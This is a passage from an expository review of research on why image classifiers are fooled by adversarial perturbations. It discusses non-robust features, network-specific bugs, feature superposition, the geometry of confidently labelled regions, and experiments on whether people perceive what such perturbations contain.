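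The difference may depend on how similar the networks are, since Nakkiran used the same design for both. Adversarial training may leave the robust classifiers with fewer usable features, so that they rely on similar ones. The attack would then work by changing those features. This would also fit Mądry and colleagues' finding that their robust network resisted perturbations made for an ordinary copy much better than those made for another robust copy. Shared features could still explain transfer in both cases, but they need not be the fragile ones that ordinary training picks up.

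### Do the features help other ways of learning?

All of these networks learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a feature that captures something real about the image should also help with other kinds of learning. Even a meaningless mark would predict the label "cat" if it were added to every picture of a cat.

The researchers tested three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They trained each kind of network on a robust or non-robust version of CIFAR-10. The non-robust version was the kind that Ilyas and colleagues used as a control for their robust set, not the relabelled images. They then used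 labels to train a simple weighted-sum classifier on each network's outputs.

Relative usefulness is the accuracy after learning from the constructed images divided by the accuracy after learning from the original ones. With contrastive learning, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set scored 0.433. Across all four methods, including ordinary learning from labels, the lowest score was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set.

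Images built from a contrastive network's non-robust features also gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning, but 18.71% with labels, 13.66% with diffusion and 10.09% (about chance) with masked images. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks trained on labels, even across architectures, but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one learning method. They also found that the robust dataset gave only limited protection against stronger attacks.

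The comparison puts the non-robust set at a disadvantage. Its images could move a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 from a randomly chosen starting picture, so their visible content is unrelated to their labels. The robust images had no such limit, and their visible content came to match their labels. A method that learns without labels will probably represent the visible content and lose a faint pattern. Its poor score on the non-robust set may therefore mean that it didn't learn the pattern, rather than that the pattern fails to predict the label.

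Li and colleagues also found that the separation between methods isn't absolute. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, but a simplified version reduced it to 33.20%. (An attack aimed directly at classification reduced it to 0.78%.)

Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2019, when they wrote that the data may contain useful non-robust features that only some models learn. That doesn't answer the objection that a real feature should serve many purposes, but the original claim was only that these patterns predict labels in ordinary images and that networks trained on labels use them. Li and colleagues' results don't contradict that claim, but they count against the stronger idea that the patterns describe the objects in a way any good learner would discover.

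### Fragile cues and shortcuts

Non-robust features and shortcuts are easy to confuse because both can predict labels in familiar data. A shortcut is exposed when conditions change. If an attack counted as such a change, every non-robust feature would support a shortcut by definition, and the two could not be distinguished. A more informative test is how well the feature predicts labels under changes that nobody designed to fool the model.

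| | Resists small perturbations | Small perturbations can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Still works in new conditions** | The outline of a stapler | A fine pixel pattern that predicts the label in newly collected photographs |
| **Fails in new conditions** | Grass behind a cow | A faint trace of one hospital's scanner |

An attacker may struggle to make grass look like sand, because their average colours usually differ by much more than the perturbation limit of 8/255. A classifier that relies on average background colour could therefore have high robust accuracy and still mislabel a cow on a beach. If it instead recognises grass by its finest texture, a small perturbation might be enough to fool it.

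A fine pixel pattern may have the opposite strengths. The CIFAR-10.1 results show that patterns carried by small perturbations can remain useful in newly collected photographs. The results don't show that such patterns would survive a different camera or heavy compression, so the pattern in the table holds only for the changes tested so far.

Fragile patterns can also be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that gives a few whiskers too much weight could be easy to fool, even though whiskers are good evidence of a cat.

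The scanner trace is an invented example of a cue with both weaknesses, but medical images provide some real evidence. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections, including tissue slides and X-rays. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where it gives 50%. Both scores are averages of the per-label accuracies, so common labels don't dominate. The study had no fixed-label version, so leaked robust cues may account for part of both scores.

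Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on fragile cues. On familiar tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained network 76.08%. When the researchers added noise, blur and other damage, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained network to 45.78%. The ranking reversed in the same way on four of the five image collections, all except the pneumonia X-rays. This suggests that some fragile cues also fail under ordinary damage, although adversarial training may have changed the networks in other ways. Because the damage was artificial, images from a new hospital would be a better test for shortcuts.

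If a small perturbation changes a classifier's label from "stapler" to "laptop", it may have added a pattern that predicts "laptop" in ordinary photographs. The experiments make this a reasonable hypothesis for a PGD attack on an ordinarily trained network, and a stronger one if separately trained networks also label the perturbed image "laptop". But the changed label doesn't show whether the pattern would stop predicting "laptop" in new rooms or with new cameras. It is therefore some evidence that the classifier uses fragile cues, but on its own only weak evidence that it uses a shortcut.

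## Flips that need no misleading feature: bugs, crowding and geometry

A classifier may switch from "stapler" to "laptop" even if the perturbation adds nothing that predicts "laptop" in other photographs. The cause could be an adversarial bug, an irregularity in one network's weights. It could also be crowding, where a network that stores more features than it has room for may register evidence for one thing as evidence for another. A more general, geometric explanation is that if the images a classifier confidently labels "laptop" are spread widely enough, some of them will lie close to almost any photograph, whatever cues the classifier uses.

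### Perturbations that fool one network only

Nakkiran wanted to find out whether a perturbation could fool a network without containing any non-robust features. PGD doesn't answer this, because it follows the gradient wherever it leads. If the target label for a picture of a dog is "aeroplane", for example, the gradient may make the picture bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran therefore trained ten extra ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights, and changed the quantity that the search minimises to

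L(x′, t) + average over i of Lᵢ(x′, y).

Here L(x′, t) is the attacked network's loss for the target label t, and Lᵢ(x′, y) is the loss of extra network i for the correct label y. The search now favours images that the attacked network labels "aeroplane" and the other ten still label "dog". Making the picture bluer would probably move all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", so it no longer helps much.

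The last column of the table shows how often another ResNet-18, trained afresh and not used in the search, also gave the target label.

| Attack | Attacked network fooled | New network fooled |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran's method fooled the attacked network almost as reliably as PGD did, but its perturbations hardly ever fooled the new network. They also failed the relabelling test, in which a network is trained on perturbed images with wrong labels. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and each class shifted to a fixed new label, the trained network gave ordinary test images their correct label only 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had therefore learned from the visible objects.

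The perturbations may contain slightly more real evidence for the wrong label than that failure suggests. The added term rewards any change that makes the ten extra networks more confident in the correct label, so the search may have made a bird more bird-like before the image was labeled "cat". Training on such images would steer the new network away from the correct labels even if the perturbations also contained a little real evidence for "cat". The transfer figures don't show whether this happened, but they show that whatever fooled the attacked network had almost no effect on another network of the same design.

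In a second demonstration, Nakkiran used a task with no fragile cues to learn. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a weighted-sum classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. After 20 passes, it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction for almost every test image. To fit a white image labelled "black" among many correctly labelled white ones, the network's output has to change steeply over a short distance. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels, so the demonstration proves that bugs can arise this way but not that they usually do.

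Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. They replied that fixing bugs would not be enough, because the examples that depend on features would remain. Their reply does not settle how much of an ordinary attack depends on bugs and how much on features.

### How much of an attack is bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues estimated how often perturbations exploit bugs rather than predictive features. They compared the attacked network with four others that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a feature predictive of the label in the data should also affect the other networks, while one that exploits a bug should barely affect them.

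For each successful attack, the researchers averaged the copies' confidences on the original image and again on the altered one. They measured how far apart these averages were with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A network that is confident about everything produces large distances, so they divided by a typical distance for the two labels:

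score = distance(original, altered) / average distance between unaltered images with those two labels.

Suppose the copies' outputs for an ordinary stapler and an ordinary laptop are typically 0.8 apart. A perturbation that moves their output for the stapler by 0.04 scores 0.05 and is mostly a bug. One that moves it by 0.8 scores 1, because it changes the output as much as replacing the stapler with a laptop typically would.

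To check whether the score separates two phenomena, the researchers made PGD images and images from Nakkiran's method with a budget of 16/255. They applied the mild random changes used in training: flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. The PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Nakkiran's non-transferring images kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the true label 85.7% of the time. A bug seems to depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values, which a slight crop or tilt usually destroys. But the contrast depends on the training, since the network had learned to give the same label after these particular changes.

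Crawford and colleagues then ran 100 steps of targeted PGD against two ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily on CIFAR-10 and one trained adversarially. In the table, a successful attack counts as a bug if its score is below 0.10. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

| Budget | Ordinary: accuracy under attack | Ordinary: bugs among successes | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: bugs among successes |
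|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs made up most of the successes against the ordinary network at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. Their share also fell on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. The shares depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, only 23.1% of the successes at 1/255 count as bugs.

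Nakkiran's method found bugs in the ordinary network within 8/255 for nearly every image, so the 0.2% figure doesn't mean that such bugs are rare. PGD probably passes through them, because it keeps raising the target label's score after the label has changed, and a larger budget gives it room to add features. The table describes what PGD finds, and a different search could find a very different mix.

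Another result suggests that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they shift slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change per pixel that altered the network's features stayed at an average of about 0.013 (3 of the 255 steps), compared with 0.051 (13 steps) with adversarial training.

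Training on a "robust" dataset, built to contain only robust features, protects a network much less than adversarial training does. When Crawford and colleagues reproduced that experiment, accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255 was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 2.0% for a network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset. They concluded that fragile features had returned. If the dataset had left only bugs, most of the successful attacks should have scored below 0.10, but only 9.6% did. And when the researchers used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset by the same recipe, the images looked like those built with an ordinary network. Images that look robust can still contain fine patterns that predict the label, and nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using them.

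The score assumes that the copies respond to a perturbation because they have learned the same features from the data. But networks with the same design and data could also share a flaw in how they store those features, in which case a perturbation might fool all of them without adding any evidence for the new label.

### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's dimension. A common hypothesis is that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space, so that the more of the feature an image contains, the further the layer's output moves in that direction. A two-dimensional layer has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of the others. Researchers call storing extra features this way superposition.

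In an invented example, a classifier tells staplers, laptops and mugs apart using a layer with two dimensions. It stores "stapler" as the direction (1, 0), "laptop" as (0, 1) and "mug" as (−0.6, 0.8). To score a label, it multiplies the layer's output by the label's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. A picture of a mug alone produces (−0.6, 0.8), which scores −0.6 for "stapler", 0.8 for "laptop" and 1 for "mug". "Mug" scores highest, so the classifier labels the picture correctly, and it also correctly labels pictures of a stapler alone and a laptop alone.

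Now an attacker adds 0.8 units of mug evidence to a picture of a stapler. The layer's output becomes (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.52, 0.64).

| | "Stapler" | "Laptop" | "Mug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapler | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Stapler with mug evidence added | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| The same, with three dimensions at right angles | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The classifier answers "laptop", although the picture contains no evidence for a laptop. With a third dimension, it would still have answered "stapler". Ordinary training does little to prevent the mistake, because pictures that contain a lot of evidence for both a stapler and a mug are rare.

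A real layer may store thousands of features, and the overlaps can be much smaller. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "laptop" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the laptop score. A weighted sum of pixels is vulnerable to the same accumulation of tiny changes, but here the changes accumulate across the network's features.

### Testing the crowding account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled crowding by changing how often each feature appeared. Rare features seldom collide, so the network stores more of them. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with a perturbation one-tenth as long as a typical input. The more crowded networks were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability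 dipped when the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

The influence also ran the other way, with adversarial training reducing the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as an adversarially trained one. However, these networks have no labels to flip, so the attacks only increased the reconstruction error.

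For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with adversarial training of different strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each layer's output from a limited number of active features. The outputs of the more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less crowding. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active for unaltered images and 351 for images altered by PGD, as one would expect if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once.

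The ResNet-18 evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small networks. Adversarial training goes with lower reconstruction error, but that doesn't show that less crowding makes a network robust. Less crowding and robustness could both result from the network using fewer fragile features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change the crowding in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability crowding causes.

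In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which they could recompute the correct answer after an attack. Each input lists several amounts of evidence for each label, and the correct answer is the label with the largest total. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are labels. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

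For this network, the best perturbation of a given length has a simple form. To turn "stapler" into "laptop", the attacker changes the evidence for each label in proportion to

v · (v_laptop − v_stapler),

where v is the direction in which the network stores that label and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add as before. In the three-label example, this gives −1 for stapler evidence, +1 for laptop evidence and +1.4 for mug evidence. The attacker does add real evidence for a laptop, but spends more of the budget on the mug. The scores for "stapler" and "laptop" draw level after a change of length 0.50, compared with 0.71 if the directions were all at right angles.

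PGD found nearly the same perturbations without being given the formula. With 6 labels in 2 dimensions, the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbation and the predicted one was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 is expected by chance. With 90 labels in 30 dimensions, it was 0.92. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were labels, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the right answer.

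The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for each label varied independently, separately trained networks stored the labels in different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for particular pairs of labels often appeared together, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the labels in a ring, the networks learned almost identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Networks can share a vulnerability, then, because their training data produce the same overlaps in each of them. A perturbation that fools every retrained copy may therefore consist partly of evidence for things that are neither the original object nor the new label.

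Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between those labels. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with only 2 dimensions for the 10 labels, and 0.16 with 10 dimensions. The stronger correlation came from a much less accurate network, which classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with 10 dimensions. An attack also has few ways to change the scores in 2 dimensions, which probably accounts for part of the correlation.

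So overlap between the labels seems to explain little for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. ImageNet may be different, because a ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 labels using 512 dimensions. Crowding may also matter more in earlier layers, which this test didn't cover. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that crowding is enough to make a network vulnerable, and leave open whether other causes matter more in practice.

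### Crowding by fragile features

The crowding account doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training should make a network store fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network drops the non-robust ones. The experiment again compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, but Elimadi multiplied 30 of them by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

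Much of this result follows from the numbers chosen. The network's error depends on squared differences, so losing a strong feature adds about 900 times as much error as losing a weak one that appears equally often. Dropping all 70 weak features adds less than a tenth as much error as dropping one strong feature. Elimadi also picked the four levels from a range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features than ordinary training. And because the task has no labels, "non-robust" here means that a feature is weak, not that it predicts a label. The experiment shows how the two accounts could fit together, but not that they do in an image classifier.

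### Regions that reach almost everywhere

The link Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and errors nearby suggested that adversarial examples could arise from distances alone, without any particular cue. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) develop a different geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all images, including meaningless ones, to which the network assigns that label with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, it must pass close to any photograph.

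To sample the set for "cat", they start from random pixel values and run a targeted search like PGD, but without a perturbation budget, until the network's confidence in "cat" exceeds 90%. They repeat this up to a million times from different random images and measure how the results vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over all D directions, the ratio is D. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, so a direction with little variation hardly counts.

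For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs with the same label. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio for a ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, gave similarly high figures, and they were just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

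Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to show why the number of dimensions should affect distance. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and is perfectly flat in the rest, with its centre at a random point. The average squared distance from another random point is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The difference between two random pixel values, each between 0 and 1, has a variance of 1/6. In every direction where the ellipsoid is flat, nothing can make up that difference, so those directions contribute (D − d)/6 in total. In the other directions, a distance remains only if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. For a CIFAR-10 image, the flat directions contribute about 509 if d is 20 but only 2 if d is 3,060. In the researchers' simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about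 50.

This model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, and changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it only 1.7. The attacks that such an ellipsoid is meant to explain would therefore usually be too small to reach it.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach 90% confidence. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the ratio. Even the most robust had a ratio of about 250, far above the photographs' 10. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for the labels with the lowest ratios, including "deer" and "dog", began to look like the animals. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

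### Does the comparison match like with like?

The figure of 3,060 comes from images that a network classifies as cats, while the figure of 10 comes from photographs of cats that people have taken. People also recognize cats in many images outside any collection of photographs, such as drawings, cats seen through static, and photographs with faint noise added in any direction. The set of images that people would call "cat" therefore also has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. So does the set for even the most robust network, because its confidence can't jump when a pixel changes by a tiny amount.

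This objection applies less to the participation ratio than the word "dimension" suggests, because the ratio gives little weight to faint variation. Suppose, for illustration, that cat photographs vary in 10 directions, with a variance of 18 in each, so the ratio is 10. Adding visible Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value raises the ratio only to about 14, even though the noisy photographs vary in all 3,072 directions. Noise that people would tolerate therefore can't explain a gap between 10 and 3,060.

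The way the researchers drew their samples is a bigger problem. Every search began with random noise, which varies almost equally in all directions, and stopped at the first image over 90%. If a network needs only a slight change before it confidently labels noise "cat", the sample is still mostly the original noise, so its ratio will be near 3,072. For ordinary networks, the changes were in fact small. The high ratio therefore largely reflects how small a change to noise can produce any label. This also weakens the test on 18 networks, because a robust network requires larger and more organised changes, which would lower the ratio whether or not it is related to the cause of adversarial examples.

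A fair comparison between people and networks would start from the same noise and change it until people confidently saw a cat. The results would surely not look like static, so people and networks differ, but nobody has measured by how much. Part of the difference may come from the networks' label list, which has no "none of these" option for static.

### Transfer, relearning and adversarial training

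The explanations differ in what a perturbation should be expected to do outside the network it was made for. The entries for geometry reflect the fact that knowing how close a region is reveals little about its direction. Two networks could both have a "laptop" region close to the stapler image and still need quite different perturbations to reach it.

| If the flip comes from | Does it fool a separately trained network? | Does it teach a new network about ordinary images? | What does adversarial training change? |
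|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Yes, if both use the same features | Yes | The network relies less on fragile features |
| Bugs | Rarely | No | The network has fewer irregularities close to images |
| Crowding | Yes, if both store features in the same arrangement | Partly | The network stores fewer features, with less overlap |
| Geometry | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Confidently labelled images vary in fewer directions |

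The fixed-label version of the relabelling experiment is the hardest result for crowding alone to explain. If a perturbation turned staplers into "laptops" only by adding mug evidence, a new network trained on the results would learn to label mugs as laptops and would do badly on ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis answer that attacks consist of overlapping combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues' formula partly supports this, since the best attack also adds real laptop evidence. But crowding then explains the experiment only together with features that predict the label.

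Most of the explanations can be true of the same network. Bugs and fragile features occur together, and the search method and budget determine which an attacker finds. Crowding describes how a network stores features, while the non-robust feature account describes which ones it learns. The geometric account describes an outcome that any of the others could produce. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone would not explain why the whole set of confidently labelled images shrinks in robust networks. But fragile features might explain this if a network that ignores faint patterns needs large, organised changes before it becomes confident.

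Researchers disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on how far an attacker can move the feature compared with how much it varies in the data. Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. To settle this, researchers would need to reduce the overlap in an ordinary image classifier without changing which features it uses, which they can't yet do.

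## Whether people perceive what a perturbation contains

Explaining the stapler labelled "laptop" as a shortcut failure implies that people don't use the cues the perturbation changed. The usual evidence is that the altered photograph still looks like a stapler, but a person could see a stapler and still respond slightly to the added pattern. People also make mistakes in noise. The link that Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and errors close to the original image therefore suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones that fool networks.

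Experiments on this question test three different claims: that people can tell an altered photograph from an untouched one, that they can guess from the pattern which label the machine gave, and, most important for shortcuts, that they use the pattern when they recognise objects. Someone may notice speckles on a photograph of a stapler without knowing that the machine labelled it "laptop", or may guess "laptop" and be just as sure as before that the object is a stapler.

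### Noticing the pattern

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged 50 images, made up of ten photographs in an untouched version and in versions with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the smallest budgets, but they identified most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. A budget of 8/255, common in CIFAR-10 experiments, is often visible on a larger photograph to someone looking for it. The participants had some help, since they saw examples first and could compare several versions of the same bird.

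How easily people notice a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged perturbations from an attack on vision-language models only 42% of the time at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% of the time at 8/255. In a second test, ten people saw 40 altered images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from each of two others.

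These studies test only whether people can detect that an image was altered. Spotting an alteration in a picture of a bird does not show that a person knows which label it was meant to produce.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess the machine's label for an image. They mostly used the evolved fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. In most of the experiments, they told people that a machine had recognised a familiar object in each image and asked which object it was. For the static-like images, people instead saw a label such as "robin" and five ordinary photographs of robins, then picked the best match from eight patches of static.

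For images of static, 81% of observers agreed with the machine at a rate above chance. The result attracted attention because Nguyen and colleagues had called such images unrecognisable to people. The 81% is a share of observers, not of correct answers. With eight images, guessing gives one match on average, so a person with two matches and six misses counts as above chance.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data to calculate how often people agreed with the classifier.

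| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned image, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned image, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images, pick one of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digit, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

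Average agreement is above the guessing rate in every row, but in the last three rows people disagreed with the machine most of the time. Dujmović and colleagues also calculated that people guessing at random among the 48 labels would have scored about 45% in the "above chance" column, because Zhou and Firestone counted half of those who scored exactly at chance as above chance. The same calculation for eight patches of static gives about 46%, which is the baseline for the 81% figure.

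When people chose among 48 labels, much of their agreement with the classifier came from a few images, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like one. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were often using a conspicuous colour or curve to rule out the other answers, so they ran new experiments that varied the answers on offer. One image, which AlexNet labels "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess against three random labels, but a much harder one against "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", since those objects can also have an orange curve. Over ten such images, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

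The choice of images mattered as much. For the same ten labels, people agreed with the network well above chance on the fooling images that other people had rated most like the object, and below chance on those rated least like it. The network was equally confident in both sets. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images by adjusting random pixels with a gradient attack on AlexNet or ResNet-18. People asked to find the "robin", for example, among three of these images performed at chance overall and not significantly above chance on any single image.

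Both ways of choosing the alternative labels can bias the results. Random labels make the task easy, and Dujmović and colleagues picked similar labels by eye, so some may have fit the picture better than the machine's answer did. But AlexNet gave its answer over 99% confidence even though all of those alternatives were on its list, so it was using more than any visible cue that left people undecided among four labels. The static-like images in the two studies also came from different algorithms, and Zhou and Firestone point out that theirs often contain a small central "object" that can be seen on very close inspection.

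*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that gives people a "Cannot tell" button. The button is there because a forced choice mixes real recognition with lucky guesses once an image has lost most of its information.

People can often guess something about the machine's label when a fooling image contains visible clues. But most of these images show no object at all, so the guesses are little evidence of what people perceive in a photograph with a pattern added to it. The perturbed digits are a closer comparison, but Zhou and Firestone asked people to set aside the digit they saw and guess what label the machine might have given instead. A correct guess under that instruction doesn't mean that the perturbation affected how anyone read the digit.

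### A glimpse of an altered photograph

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested recognition more directly. They altered photographs of cats so that ten ImageNet networks would classify them as dogs, and vice versa, and did the same with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbage. Each network first blurred the image away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, large enough for people to notice but, in the researchers' judgement, too small to change what someone with time to look would see in the picture.

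Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. The short exposure led people to make enough mistakes for a small effect to show up. It was also meant to limit further processing in the brain, like the static in Geirhos and colleagues' noise experiment.

Any visible pattern might cause mistakes by spoiling the picture. To control for this, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This preserves the perturbation's size and general character, but the inverted versions changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the perturbation the right way up, by between 4 and 9 percentage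 points (a 95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two-thirds of the typical spread between people (Cohen's d = 0.66). Counting each person once for each pair of categories they saw, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases.

The upside-down perturbation is an imperfect control because it no longer lines up with the photograph. The upright one does, so it may hide the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues found some sign of this when they gave 50 people unlimited time to view the cat and dog images. The error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation, compared with 8.9% for the control.

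Another condition avoided this problem because neither of the available answers was correct. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane was altered towards either "cat" or "dog", and people had to choose between those two. Elsayed and colleagues found that people picked the intended label more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, so the perturbation did more than degrade the picture. The bias was statistically significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

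This is the best evidence that people use what a perturbation contains when they recognise objects, but it applies only to pictures seen briefly. Elsayed and colleagues report that the altered pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

### Two altered copies and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to measure the influence of much smaller perturbations in ordinary viewing. When a photograph clearly shows an omelette, people will call it an omelette even if a perturbation adds slight evidence for "cat". The researchers therefore showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more cat-like. The omelette is equally visible in both copies, so only the perturbations can make one look more cat-like than the other.

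The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255, and nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, which had different controls:

- Both copies show a cat, with one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. The question is a natural one, but an attack that merely sharpens one copy and blurs the other could produce the same choices.
- Both copies show something else. One has a perturbation towards "cat" and the other has the mirror image of that perturbation. The two patterns are equally strong, but people might choose whichever copy looks more distorted. A follow-up found that the cat-directed copies did look more distorted, but that this didn't explain the choices.
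- One copy is altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People answer both "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?" about the same two pictures. A general preference for the sharper or stranger copy can't explain answers that change with the question, although asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd.

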